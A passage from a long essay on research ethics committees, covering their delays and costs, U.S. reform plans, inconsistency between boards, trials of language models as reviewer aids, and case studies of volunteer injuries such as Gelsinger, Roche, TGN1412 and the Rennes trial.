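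ISIS-2 avoids this difficulty because the consent process slowed recruitment, and a trial can't finish until it has enough patients. But the example bears more on how researchers seek consent than on waiting for a committee. In the stroke experiment by Emanuel and colleagues, people understood the shorter consent form better, so researchers may be able to save some of this time without leaving out information that matters to patients.

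First Things' *Human Subjects Research Ethics Protections Should Not be Dilluted* objects to weighing the protection of participants against the speed of research. It argues that protection has always come first since Nuremberg, and that such weighing is the utilitarian reasoning the rules were meant to keep out. This is a good objection to exposing volunteers to more danger so that a cure arrives sooner, but it doesn't justify delays that protect nobody, such as leaving an application unread for three weeks. Whitney and Schneider's calculation is useful for deciding how urgently to remove such delays, but it can't show how many there are.

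### What review costs in time and money

There are few good measurements of how much ethics review burdens researchers. Silberman and Kahn's *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* reviewed the American evidence in 2011. It concluded that review certainly burdens researchers, but that the studies were too limited to show by how much or to guide reform. The one exception was trials at many sites, where review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome. The paper also noted that no national system collected this information.

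The Australian figures at least separate the committees' time from the researchers'. The committees took an average of 45 days, slightly more than the 30 to 40 days that international standards typically allow. The total time ranged from 33 to 165 days. A researcher with a one-year grant could cope with the shortest of these but would lose almost half the year to the longest.

Estimates of the cost in money vary more. Whitney and Schneider cited scattered data suggesting that compliance with ethics regulation could take up as much as 15 per cent of a research budget, or $150,000 of a $1 million grant. *Time and costs of the ethics approval process for retrospective studies* (Linderkamp, Papazacharias and colleagues, 2026) gives much lower figures for studies of existing records in Hanover, Germany. It estimates about 4 to 10 hours of work for the applicant, worth roughly €160 to €390 at a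 hospital doctor's pay, and 4.5 to 8.5 hours for the committee. But the hours were estimated by ChatGPT and Gemini, so these figures are little better than informed guesses. They also leave out the value of any findings that were delayed.

*Exempting low-risk health and medical research from ethics reviews*, a comparison of four countries, cites a much larger number, a 2009 estimate that 85 per cent of biomedical research funding, about $170 billion a year, is avoidably wasted. Inefficient regulation is only one of the causes, along with useless research questions, bad design and unpublished results. A committee that turned down a badly designed study would reduce this waste, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole sum, or any known share of it, to ethics review.

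Delay also affects people who want to join a trial now. Undark (2024) interviewed Seliger, who had terminal cancer, hoped to enter one of two specialised trials, and was frustrated that bureaucratic hurdles could delay them. He might not have benefited from either trial, but he had no better option and very little time. Defenders of review cannot easily answer his case by pointing to the harm that review prevents, because he was already dying of cancer.

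### Operation TrialBlazer

The American government has now taken up much of the critics' case. On 22 June 2026, HHS launched a programme to speed up clinical trials and keep them in the United States. Its plan, *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), reports that China had 39 per cent of the world's registered trials in 2024 and that Australian trials can begin within 70 days of a final protocol. In the United States, the FDA takes 30 days to review an application to test a new drug in people. HHS says that other requirements, "including Institutional Review Board (IRB) approval and contract negotiation", can then add as much as 13 months.

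The 13 months is an upper limit on the time taken by ethics review, because it includes the time that hospitals and companies spend arguing about money and legal terms. If American boards took 77 days, as review did in New South Wales, they would account for about a fifth of the 13 months.

HHS's own account of the causes supports the defenders here. Much of the delay occurs before the company applies to the FDA, often because it is running tests the agency doesn't need at that stage. On average, 380 days pass between a company's request for a preliminary meeting with the FDA and its application. Agreeing a budget with a hospital can take several months. Companies also cause delays by changing their protocols, and in an HHS study, 45 per cent of those changes were judged at least somewhat avoidable.

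Australia is a poor example for anyone who wants less ethics review, because it sped up trial approval by relying on its ethics committees and reducing the government's role. Under the notification scheme that HHS admires, a committee does most of the assessment of whether a trial is acceptable, and the national regulator is only notified.

Unlike Whitney, HHS worries that companies will take early trials, and the investment that follows, to other countries. But moving a trial abroad is different from never running it, because a drug first tested in Sydney may reach patients in Chicago just as soon.

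The proposals on IRBs themselves are limited. HHS identifies two causes of delay. Some boards won't look at a protocol until the FDA has cleared it, so the two reviews happen one after the other. In trials without federal funding, each hospital may also have its own board review the same document. To address the first problem, the FDA plans a pilot that would encourage boards to start earlier. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that outside institutions would help companies prepare for board review while the FDA application was still in progress. This would save time without removing any protection, although a board might have to review the protocol again if the FDA demanded changes.

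To address the second problem, the FDA proposed a rule in 2022 that would make one board responsible for all the sites in a trial, as the Common Rule already does for most federally funded research. The FDA had still not made the rule final when Retraction Watch (2025) reported on the subject.

Using a single IRB for all sites is the reform with the best evidence behind it, because duplicate review is the only burden that Silberman and Kahn thought the studies had established. Review by many local boards also makes a delay more likely. If a trial has 30 sites and each local board has a 10 per cent chance of a serious delay, the chance that at least one site is seriously delayed is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. The other sites can start without it, but they will have to recruit more patients or wait. With a single IRB, however, one board's mistake applies at every site, and more of the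 country's research passes through fewer boards. A single IRB also has as much reason to be cautious as a local one, and perhaps more, because it would take the blame for all 30 sites.

### The planned revision of the Common Rule

HHS separately plans to revise the Common Rule itself. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the planned rule as "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight" (Regulation Identifier Number 0937-AA16). HHS says in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it wants to uphold protections while reducing "burden and ambiguity" for researchers, boards and institutions.

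No draft of the plan is public yet. APLU's summary, updated in July 2026, lists it at the proposed rule stage, meaning that HHS intends to publish a proposal and invite comments. *Public Policy Research Ethics Resources*, a tracker run by PRIM&R, a professional body for research ethics, also lists it as upcoming. Significant regulations normally go to the White House for review before publication, but this one was not on the official list of pending reviews, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, on 4 December 2026. The existing rule therefore still applies in full.

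The first of three changes HHS has named is to exempt more kinds of low-risk research. Defenders reply that exemptions and expedited review already exist. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that research on information or tissue samples that don't readily identify anyone falls outside the Common Rule. It also reports that advances in AI and large-scale data analysis have raised new questions about whether the rule protects people well enough, so some of the pressure for reform is for more oversight.

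Critics can answer that lighter review is still review, and that somebody has to fill in a form to prove a study doesn't need it. *Exempting low-risk health and medical research* accepts that review is important for studies that put participants at considerable physical or psychological risk, and criticizes it in categories where it doesn't add protection. The two sides could agree to exempt Schrag's interviews and Schneider's harmless protocols, since this wouldn't affect the review of a liver biopsy.

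It is harder to say which exemptions would be safe. Molly Klote, a former head of the Office for Human Research Protections, told Retraction Watch that she had wanted to add one for implementation science, which studies how to get proven treatments into everyday use. The Michigan checklist project was roughly this kind of research. She also doubted the value of limited IRB review, a short check that the 2017 revision requires for some exempt studies. But she had no data on whether it worked, and she didn't want to change it without evidence because each change affects institutions so much. HHS now seems to face much the same lack of data.

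The second change concerns undue influence, which means getting someone's agreement through an excessive or improper offer or by exploiting a relationship. A very large payment for the liver biopsy or a request from the patient's own doctor might count. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, reads the plan as an attempt to strip vulnerable people of protection so that companies can make money. Gill also quotes HHS's argument that, without changes to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities", the rules can impede both participants' safety and scientific breakthroughs.

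That quotation doesn't establish what HHS will do. The Common Rule requires boards to guard against undue influence but never defines it. A clear definition could help boards decide whether a payment is too high, but a narrow one could stop them from objecting when a doctor recruits patients who are afraid to say no. This change deserves closer attention than the others because it could affect risky trials as well as harmless ones, and because it concerns whether consent is voluntary.

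The third change would make it easier to alter an approved study. Researchers now need the board's agreement even to correct a telephone number on a consent form, although one member can approve minor changes alone. Dropping that step for trivial corrections would not make participants less safe. The definition of "trivial" matters, though, because moving a blood test from the second week to the fourth might look like a scheduling change and still delay the discovery of liver damage.

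Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that HHS acknowledges in its agenda entry that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the new rules differently. He mentions fears for participants' protection in a 29 September report in *Science*, but cautions that nothing published so far shows that HHS will free all clinical trials from review or abolish informed consent. He also asks who would decide that a study is exempt. If researchers could decide this for their own work, the decision would rest with the people who have most to gain from starting quickly.

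## Whether different committees reach the same decision

American boards apply the same rules differently. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and found 43 studies with data on how American boards are organised, how they work and what they decide. Boards that reviewed the same multi-site study often read the federal regulations differently, took very different amounts of time and made different decisions. None of the 43 studies measured how well boards protect participants.

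Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues published a broader review in 2015. They searched more databases, accepted studies from any country, and included research on what investigators and participants think of ethics review, which Abbott and Grady had left out. Of the 198 studies they found, 61 dealt with variation between committees. None was a controlled trial, such as one comparing decisions on the same protocols by committees that work in two different ways. There is therefore plenty of evidence that committees differ, but little about what would make them differ less.

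More recent work has looked at possible causes. *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, a 2025 survey of IRB chairs at American medical schools and health systems, reports that chairs would welcome more help in weighing the risks and benefits of early trials. Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, collected studies of who sits on boards and what they know. Neither line of research directly measures how far boards' decisions diverge, which requires putting the same study before many boards.

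### One study at 43 clinics

In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green and colleagues (2006) describe trying to run one study at 43 primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to veterans. The study was observational, so nobody would receive an experimental treatment, and the researchers had designed it to qualify for expedited review.

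Ten sites gave the study expedited review and 31 sent it to the full board. One site exempted it from review, although it didn't qualify for an exemption, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12 per cent wanted any change to the substance or procedures of the study. Most of the others wanted different wording in the consent form.

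Twelve sites also asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. A board can increase the risk without meaning to, for instance by requiring signed forms that record who took part in a confidential study.

*Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* describes a study in which a team visited five hospitals for two days each to watch heart operations and interview staff about hazards. One hospital's board declared the study exempt, while another required full committee review and spoken consent from both patients and operating-room staff. Approval took between six weeks and six months.

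*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) reports closer agreement. Of 14 boards that dealt with the same quality-improvement study, 12 used expedited review and two held a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent. Approval took only two weeks on average after application.

In all three cases, the variation was reported by the researchers who had needed the approvals. Researchers whose study passes easily through 40 boards have less reason to write a paper about it, so boards probably disagree less often than the published cases suggest. The studies were also low-risk, and much of the disagreement was over how much review they needed. Boards might agree more or less often about a riskier study, such as a trial that includes a liver biopsy.

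### What chairs regard as a minor risk

In *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, Shah, Whittle and colleagues asked everyone about the same imaginary cases to remove the differences between sites. In the summer of 2002 they telephoned the chairs of American boards that reviewed research on children, and 188 of the 224 eligible chairs took part. They asked each chair to assign one of the three risk levels in the federal rules to procedures performed on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. The table gives the percentage who chose each level for six of the procedures. The rows don't add up to 100 because chairs could say that they didn't know.

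| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase over minimal risk | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood sample | 81 | 17 | 1 |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48 | 35 | 9 |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44 | 29 | 19 |
| Allergy skin test | 23 | 43 | 27 |
| Drug with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death | 7 | 30 | 59 |
| Spinal tap without sedation | 2 | 16 | 78 |

The classification matters because a board can't approve a procedure in the last column unless it might directly benefit the child. Most chairs agreed about the blood sample and the spinal tap, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the spinal cord with a needle. They disagreed much more about the procedures in between.

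The drug is the most revealing case because the chairs had no reason to disagree about how dangerous it was. They were told that a single dose carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and had no other harmful effects. Yet 37 per cent put it in one of the two lower categories and 59 per cent in the highest. Two chairs picked at random from those who gave an answer would have about a 48 per cent chance of disagreeing about whether the risk was low enough for approval, compared with 50 per cent if every chair had tossed a coin.

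Shah and colleagues estimate that a car trip across town in rush hour exposes a child to about the same risk of death as the drug, so they think the stricter chairs were mistaken. If the risk of the trip is instead 1 in 300,000 or less, the drug is at least three times as dangerous. Whichever figure is right, the chairs must have had different ideas about how risky a child's daily life is, or about how large an increase counts as minor.

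A lack of information better explains the split over allergy tests. A chair might reasonably have wondered how frightening a child would find the test, and the question included no data on that. Still, the test is routine, and the definition of minimal risk includes routine tests, so it is odd that 70 per cent of chairs rated it above minimal risk.

Nineteen chairs counted payment as a direct benefit to the child, although the federal guidebook for boards said not to. A board that made this mistake could approve a dangerous procedure because the child would be paid for it.

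Chairs aged 60 or over were also more likely than those under 50 to rate several procedures as lower risk, including the single blood sample. Professional background and years on a board had no significant effect. Only 36 of the chairs were 60 or over, so the size of the age effect is very uncertain.

The survey may overstate the disagreement between whole boards. The chairs answered by telephone and couldn't consult colleagues. At a real meeting, a paediatrician might tell a nervous chair that children have allergy tests every day.

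### What boards talk about

Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, recorded 20 review board meetings at ten leading American medical centres between 2006 and 2009. The boards reviewed 104 protocols at these meetings. The researchers read each application to see which of the Common Rule's criteria it failed to address adequately, then checked whether anyone at the meeting raised those points.

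| Criterion | Applications that didn't deal with it adequately | Reviews in which the board didn't raise it either |
|---|---|---|
| Minimised risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Risks compared with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Fair selection | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Safety monitoring | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Protection of vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |

In half of the 104 reviews, neither the application nor the board's discussion adequately compared the study's risks with its benefits. The boards discussed consent in 102 of the reviews, and in 92 they questioned it or asked for changes.

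This result is awkward for people who defend committees' power to refuse studies that volunteers want to join. They rely mostly on the committee's judgement of risk, but the boards paid attention to consent more regularly than to risk, and Edwards and colleagues would let them check consent anyway. Lidz told Relias Media, in *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, that boards often took a study's benefits for granted. He accepted that whether research will teach anyone anything is "a really hard question for an IRB to tackle successfully".

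A member who said nothing about risks and benefits at a meeting might have read the protocol beforehand, decided that the benefits obviously justified the risks, and seen no need to say so. Lidz was impressed by how thoughtful the discussions were, and suggested that chairs could use a checklist to cover anything left out. Lidz and colleagues did not give the boards identical protocols, so their results can't show how often two boards would have reached opposite decisions. But the results do suggest that boards could differ because nobody is sure to raise the balance of risks and benefits, and the outcome may depend on whether a member happens to think of it that day.

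### Deciding by past cases

Chance can't fully explain why boards reach different decisions, because boards also develop habits. In *Behind Closed Doors*, the historian and sociologist Laura Stark (2011) combines observations of board meetings with a history of the American rules. She argues that boards rely on "local precedents". When members face a difficult protocol, they compare it with studies they have reviewed before and try to treat it the same way.

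Suppose the boards at two hospitals each review a proposal for a research biopsy for the first time. On one board, a surgeon who has performed hundreds of biopsies without a serious problem persuades the others to approve it. On the other, a member remembers a patient who bled to death, and the board refuses. When the liver trial arrives five years later, each board follows its earlier decision. Both are consistent, and a researcher who works at only one of the hospitals may find its board quite predictable. But the boards still disagree, and the disagreement is harder to resolve now that each has a precedent to follow.

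Following precedent is sensible because it saves time and stops a board from treating one researcher more harshly than another for the same proposal. But judges publish their reasons and higher courts can overrule them, whereas an IRB's decisions normally stay inside the institution, so a board may never learn that 20 others have decided the same question differently.

John Lantos, a professor of paediatrics, called boards' decisions about minimal risk in children "amateurish" and "idiosyncratic", MDedge reports. He proposed regional or national "pediatric research courts" that would hear cases, publish their rulings and set precedents. Published rulings would let boards learn from each other and let outsiders criticise bad reasoning. They could also spread a mistake from one hospital to the whole country, so the courts would need some way to overturn their own rulings.

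A single IRB would have given all 43 clinics in Green's study the same answer and spared them the repeated reviews, but it might have been the board that thought the study too risky.

Disagreement can even be useful when boards notice different dangers. If ten boards each had an independent 30 per cent chance of spotting a hidden hazard, there would be about a 97 per cent chance that at least one would find it. But the discovery would protect all the participants only if that board told the others or the researchers changed the protocol everywhere.

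### Telling mistakes from reasonable differences

Two boards can disagree about the liver biopsy without either making a mistake. They may differ on whether better knowledge of scarring is worth an expected 0.5 serious bleeds. Their hospitals may also differ. A board at a small hospital with no surgeon on duty at night has a reason to refuse a biopsy that a large hospital could manage safely. If many local patients speak little English, a board may need to insist on a translated consent form that would be unnecessary elsewhere.

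The case for local review rests partly on differences of this kind. Times Higher Education's *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), a review of Stark's book, also mentions that she describes boards as "declarative bodies". She means that a board makes a study acceptable by declaring it acceptable, much as a registrar makes two people married. Later events may show that a board misjudged a fact, such as the risk of bleeding, but they can't show how much risk the knowledge was worth.

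Researchers can therefore identify a mistake most easily where a rule or a fact gives a clear answer. Green found, for example, that one site exempted a study that didn't qualify and two insisted on changes that made participants less safe. The 31 sites that chose full review may have wasted time, but they broke no rule, because the Common Rule permits expedited review without requiring it. The board that refused the study was probably too cautious, since almost every other site accepted it, but a majority can be wrong, and the board may have known something about its own clinic that justified refusing.

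Shah's survey rules out local conditions as the cause of disagreement, because every chair was asked about the same hypothetical children. It can't always distinguish mistakes from differences in values, since a chair who calls a 1 in 100,000 chance of death more than minor may think that children deserve stricter protection. Counting payment as a benefit is more clearly a mistake. Lidz's recordings show whether boards addressed the questions the law requires, but a board could discuss all of them and still make a bad decision.

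Silberman and Kahn found in the American literature that boards reviewing identical protocols sometimes asked for conflicting changes, which might reflect different values or circumstances. They also found that some boards took positions contrary to federal policy guidance, which is harder to excuse. Nobody has established what share of the variation is error, because most studies count differences without first deciding which answers would be acceptable.

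### Language models as assistants to reviewers

Some researchers hope that language models would make review more consistent, because a model could apply the same checks to every protocol. Most published tests have involved simple tasks. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to extract information from Japanese research protocols and consent forms. GPT-4o identified a study's objectives with 80 per cent accuracy and its design with 100 per cent accuracy. A board needs this information before it can judge a study, but finding a trial's objective is much easier than deciding whether that objective justifies a biopsy.

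*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested models on a task closer to a committee's routine work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot checked the information sheets in six clinical trial applications against the British regulator's standards. The models answered 32 standard questions about each application, and two blinded reviewers assessed the answers. Claude was the most accurate and found more departures from the guidance than the other models. This is a fairly good test because the reviewers could check the answers against written standards. However, six applications are too few to show how often a model would miss a rare but serious omission.

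Other projects give models a larger part in the discussion. *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research* (2025) used a model to discuss ethical issues in medical studies, partly because committees vary in their opinions and can't easily recruit more members. *EthicAlly* (2025) describes a prototype that helps students and researchers in the social sciences and humanities assess their own plans. The paper recommends repeating tests of this kind when much better models appear. Such models now exist, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably understate what current models can do.

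Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Development of application-specific large language models to facilitate research ethics review*, propose language models built for IRBs, with people still making the critical decisions. They call for pilot studies to test whether this would work. In *Chat-IRB*, an interview about the proposal, one of its authors suggests that a model could prompt a board to reconsider or give further reasons when a planned decision departs from its past ones. This could catch careless departures. But if Stark is right, a board's past decisions are also one of the main reasons it differs from other boards. A model that held boards to their own past decisions would then make each one more consistent without reducing the differences between them.

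It would also be a mistake to judge a model by how often it agrees with a board. Suppose a board approved 95 of its last 100 protocols. A program that approved everything would agree with it 95 per cent of the time and would never protect anyone. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

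Here the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.95, so kappa is zero. A kappa of one would mean perfect agreement, but it would show only that the model had learned to copy the board. If the board counted payment as a benefit to children, such a model would too.

*Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports that supporters want AI models to find errors and omissions so that committee members can spend more time on harder questions. Critics fear that members will rely on the models too much and that the models will perpetuate biases. If every committee used the same model, committees might also miss the same hazards. They would then disagree less, but they would be more likely to all miss a danger the model had overlooked.

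### A test with an agreed standard

A better study would begin by defining which decisions count as mistakes. Researchers could write 30 realistic protocols and put serious faults in some of them, such as a missing plan for stopping a drug when patients bleed. Before any board saw the protocols, a panel of scientists, regulators, former participants and experienced board members would sort them into those that were clearly acceptable, those that were clearly unacceptable, and those that sensible boards could decide either way.

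Several boards would review each protocol without knowing the panel's verdict or one another's decisions. Approving a clearly unacceptable study or refusing a clearly acceptable one would count as an error, but disagreement over the remaining protocols would not. Some copies of a protocol would differ only in relevant local facts, such as whether the hospital had a surgeon on duty at night, to test whether boards respond to them. The researchers could also send a board a disguised version of a protocol it had reviewed a year earlier. If the board changed its decision for no good reason, local values and precedents could not explain the difference.

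Researchers could use the same protocols to run the kind of controlled trial that Nicholls and colleagues looked for and didn't find. They could randomly assign some boards to use Lidz's checklist, some to use a language model, and some to work as usual, then compare how many errors each group made.

The hardest part would be agreeing on the standard. In *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight*, Abdirisak describes the first systematic analysis of ten existing measures of IRB quality, and notes that boards rarely face the scrutiny they apply to researchers. A panel might reproduce the habits of the boards its members came from, so it would have to publish its reasons and let others challenge them. If the panel could agree on only a few of the 30 protocols, much of the variation between boards would probably reflect real uncertainty about acceptable risk, which better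 training or software would not remove.

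## Whether committees prevent harm

Even if committees agreed about every protocol, they might not make participants any safer. Researchers can count the deaths and injuries that occur in approved studies, but not those that committees prevented.

Suppose the liver board makes the researchers exclude patients who bleed easily, and none of the 100 patients then has a serious bleed. Even if the exclusion did nothing and each patient's risk stayed at 1 in 200, there was about a 61 per cent chance that none of them would have one. If one patient does have a serious bleed, the board may still have reduced the risk. The doctors, the company and the FDA would also have been trying to prevent bleeding, so any real improvement might be due to them rather than the board.

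Most research on committees has dealt with easier questions than whether they prevent harm. In Nicholls and colleagues' *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, 147 of the 198 studies assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants. Committee members also have little evidence of whether they prevent harm. *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members* reports that when researchers asked members how they knew they had done a good job, the answers mentioned feedback 15 times, the outcomes of research five times and the rarity of research disasters three times.

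APS Observer's *The IRB Review System* argues that the number of problems a committee finds does not measure its effectiveness, and suggests comparing incident rates between decades. But Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, point out that after a country sets up committees, injuries may rise because researchers have moved on to more serious diseases. The invented figures below show how injuries could rise even if committees made every kind of study a quarter safer.

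| | Before committees | After committees |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in low-risk studies | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Rate of serious harm in those studies | 0.1% | 0.075% |
| Participants in high-risk studies | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Rate of serious harm in those studies | 2% | 1.5% |
| Expected number of people seriously harmed | 29 | about 50 |

Coleman and Bouësseau think that almost any review would help in a country that has none, because researchers would at least have to write a protocol and record consent. That is plausible, but it gives little indication of how much protection an established system provides.

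### Jesse Gelsinger

Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disease in which the liver cannot clear ammonia properly. In September 1999, researchers in a University of Pennsylvania trial infused his liver with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the affected gene. The trial was designed to find a safe dose, so nobody expected him to benefit. He died four days after the infusion from a massive immune reaction to the virus.

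Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* reports that the IRBs of two hospitals, the FDA, and an NIH committee on gene research all reviewed the trial. The NIH committee approved it by 12 votes to one, with four abstentions. Some of its members objected to enrolling people with mild disease and to infusing the virus directly into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to use the general bloodstream instead, but later returned to the liver infusion at the FDA's request, and nobody told the NIH committee.

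The reviewers therefore knew about the main danger, and the consent form warned of life-threatening liver failure. They had to decide whether to expose adults who were fairly well or babies who were dying of the disease to that danger. The adults could consent for themselves, and doctors could more easily recognise a side effect in them, but the babies had more to gain. Steinbrook thinks either choice can be defended and criticised, so the approval wasn't obviously a mistake.

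The more serious failures came later. Earlier participants had developed liver damage severe enough that the protocol required the researchers to pause the trial, but they didn't tell the FDA immediately. On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver was working less well than the protocol required. Some monkeys had died after receiving about 15 times his dose. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA rips into Penn gene study* (2000) reported that the researchers saw little relevance in three of the animal cases because two monkeys belonged to unrelated studies and the third had received a far larger dose, but the FDA disagreed.

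The FDA also concluded that James Wilson, the trial's sponsor and the head of the university's gene therapy institute, had given its IRB "misleading and inaccurate statements", according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA seeks to disqualify Penn researcher* (2000). Wilson contested many of the findings. In a letter to Wilson, the agency alleged that he had broken the rules "repeatedly and deliberately" (FDA, 2002). According to Penn Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005), the university and a children's hospital each paid more than $500,000 to settle allegations that included false statements to the IRBs. The institutions and researchers denied wrongdoing, and the university maintained that nobody could have foreseen the death.

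If the allegations were true, the university's board lacked the facts it needed to stop the trial. The board might have got them by asking for every participant's liver results before each increase in dose. But the office that staffed the university's boards had only five full-time employees in 1998, and by 2000 the university was running more than 3,900 studies on people.

By 2005 the office had 23 employees, and the university had begun to monitor risky studies itself and require training before a board would review a protocol. The FDA and NIH tightened their monitoring of gene therapy. When they reminded researchers of their duty to report adverse events, NIH received nearly 700 reports, including some of deaths from before Gelsinger's. The official count of injuries had been low partly because researchers weren't reporting them.

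### Ellen Roche

Roche was a healthy 24-year-old technician at a Johns Hopkins asthma centre. In May 2001 she volunteered for an experiment on how the lungs keep their airways open, in which she inhaled hexamethonium, an old blood pressure drug, to block certain nerves. She started coughing the next day, her lungs failed, and she died about a month later.

The application to the IRB relied on a few published studies in which about 20 people had inhaled hexamethonium. This is very weak evidence of safety, because a drug that seriously injured one person in 20 would have about a 36 per cent chance of injuring none of them. Papers from the 1950s had linked hexamethonium to lung damage in patients who took it for high blood pressure, but the lead researcher's search had missed them. The Office for Human Research Protections concluded that the IRB should have obtained this information, which was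 available through routine database searches and in recent textbooks. The IRB had also approved a consent form that called the drug a medication without explaining that inhaling it was experimental.

The board mainly showed poor judgement, because it could see how little evidence it had and didn't ask for more. But it also didn't know that the first volunteer to inhale the drug had developed a cough and breathlessness that lasted about a week. The researcher had not reported this before Roche took her dose.

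The office found that review boards at Johns Hopkins had never discussed most protocols individually at their meetings. After the shutdown in July 2001, the university added review boards, spent much more on them and required more careful literature searches. In *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, 77 per cent of board chairs said that a program summarising the published evidence on a drug would be useful for early neurology trials, and 67 per cent wanted advice from an outside scientific group. Such a program would have helped Roche only if it had searched papers from the 1950s.

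### TGN1412 in London

In March 2006, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate certain immune cells. Two others received a placebo. The six began to fall ill within about 90 minutes and later suffered organ failure. All survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

The British medicines regulator and a local ethics committee had both approved the trial after seeing results in which monkeys tolerated 500 times the trial dose. The regulator's investigation found no fault in how the drug had been made or given, and attributed the injuries to an effect that the animal tests had not predicted. Scientists later found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lacked the receptor through which the drug had triggered the reaction in people, which the committee could not have known in 2006.

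However, the committee could have questioned the timetable. The men received the drug about ten minutes apart, so all six had been dosed before the first became seriously ill. The committee didn't need to understand the antibody to ask why the researchers couldn't dose one man and wait a day before dosing the others. The animal tests would still have been misleading, but probably only one man would have been hurt.

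A British government expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff also criticised how the company had chosen the dose. The company had taken the highest dose that did monkeys no harm and divided it by a safety factor. The group estimated that the resulting dose would occupy about 90 per cent of the drug's targets in the body, a high level for the first human test of a drug meant to stimulate the immune system. It recommended starting such drugs at the lowest dose expected to have any effect, and leaving time between dosing the first volunteers. European guidance adopted similar precautions in 2007. A pharmacologist could have calculated the occupancy before the trial, but most ethics committees would have relied on the regulator to do so.

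### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes

BIA 10-2474 was a drug from the Portuguese company Bial that blocked an enzyme involved in pain and mood. By January 2016, 84 volunteers had taken it at a clinic in Rennes, France, without serious harm. Six men then began taking 50 milligrams a day, and on the fifth day one of them went to hospital with neurological symptoms. The clinic gave the other five men their next dose the following morning. The first man died, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms, some of them severe.

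The French medicines agency and an ethics committee approved the trial in the summer of 2015, when the drug had been tested in animals but not in people. France's social affairs inspectorate found that the approval broke no rules. It blamed the clinic for giving the next doses without checking the condition of a volunteer who had fallen ill, for not telling the other volunteers about him so that they could reconsider taking part, and for informing the agency late. None of these failures was in the protocol that the committee had read six months earlier.

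A separate panel of scientists criticised the planned dose increases. The previous group had taken 20 milligrams a day, and much smaller amounts were enough to block the enzyme almost completely, so going up to 50 milligrams added risk for little scientific gain. The committee could have asked what the trial would learn from doses above those needed for the drug's full effect, and required the researchers to stop all dosing if any participant went to hospital. European regulators revised their guidance in 2017 to cover repeated doses, maximum doses and rules for stopping.

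### Missing facts and missed questions

If committees had asked better questions before approval, they would probably have saved Roche and spared five of the six men in London. They might also have helped in Rennes, if a committee had insisted on a strict stopping rule and the clinic had followed it. Better questions would have helped Gelsinger least, because the reviewers of his trial did argue about the risks but didn't receive a full account of what happened during the trial.

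These failures need different remedies. A board that overlooks a danger in the protocol would benefit from more expert members or a proper literature search. A board that doesn't hear about a sick volunteer needs faster reports, or somebody other than the researcher to send them. Adding another body to approve the protocol may not help with either problem. National regulators had cleared three of these four trials, and each reviewer may assume that another has checked the difficult part.

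Judging committees by these cases alone would be unfair, because the cases are famous for having gone wrong, and a protocol that a committee stopped in time would never have made the news.

### How often healthy volunteers come to harm

Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues reported much more reassuring figures in *Quantifying the risks of non-oncology phase I research in healthy volunteers* (2015). They analysed 394 early trials run by the drug company Pfizer between 2004 and 2011. Among 11,028 participants who received a study drug, there were 34 serious adverse events, or about 0.31 per cent, and no deaths. Serious adverse events include death, life-threatening illness and hospital admission, whether or not the drug caused them. The review of 276 infection trials discussed earlier found a rate of roughly 0.16 per cent, also with no deaths.

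These rates are low, but as with the infection trials, the absence of deaths doesn't rule out a small risk of death. In the London and Rennes trials, a single drug injured several people at once, so the number of trials matters as well as the number of participants. If one early trial in 1,000 ends like the London trial, there is about a 67 per cent chance that a set of 394 trials contains no such disaster.

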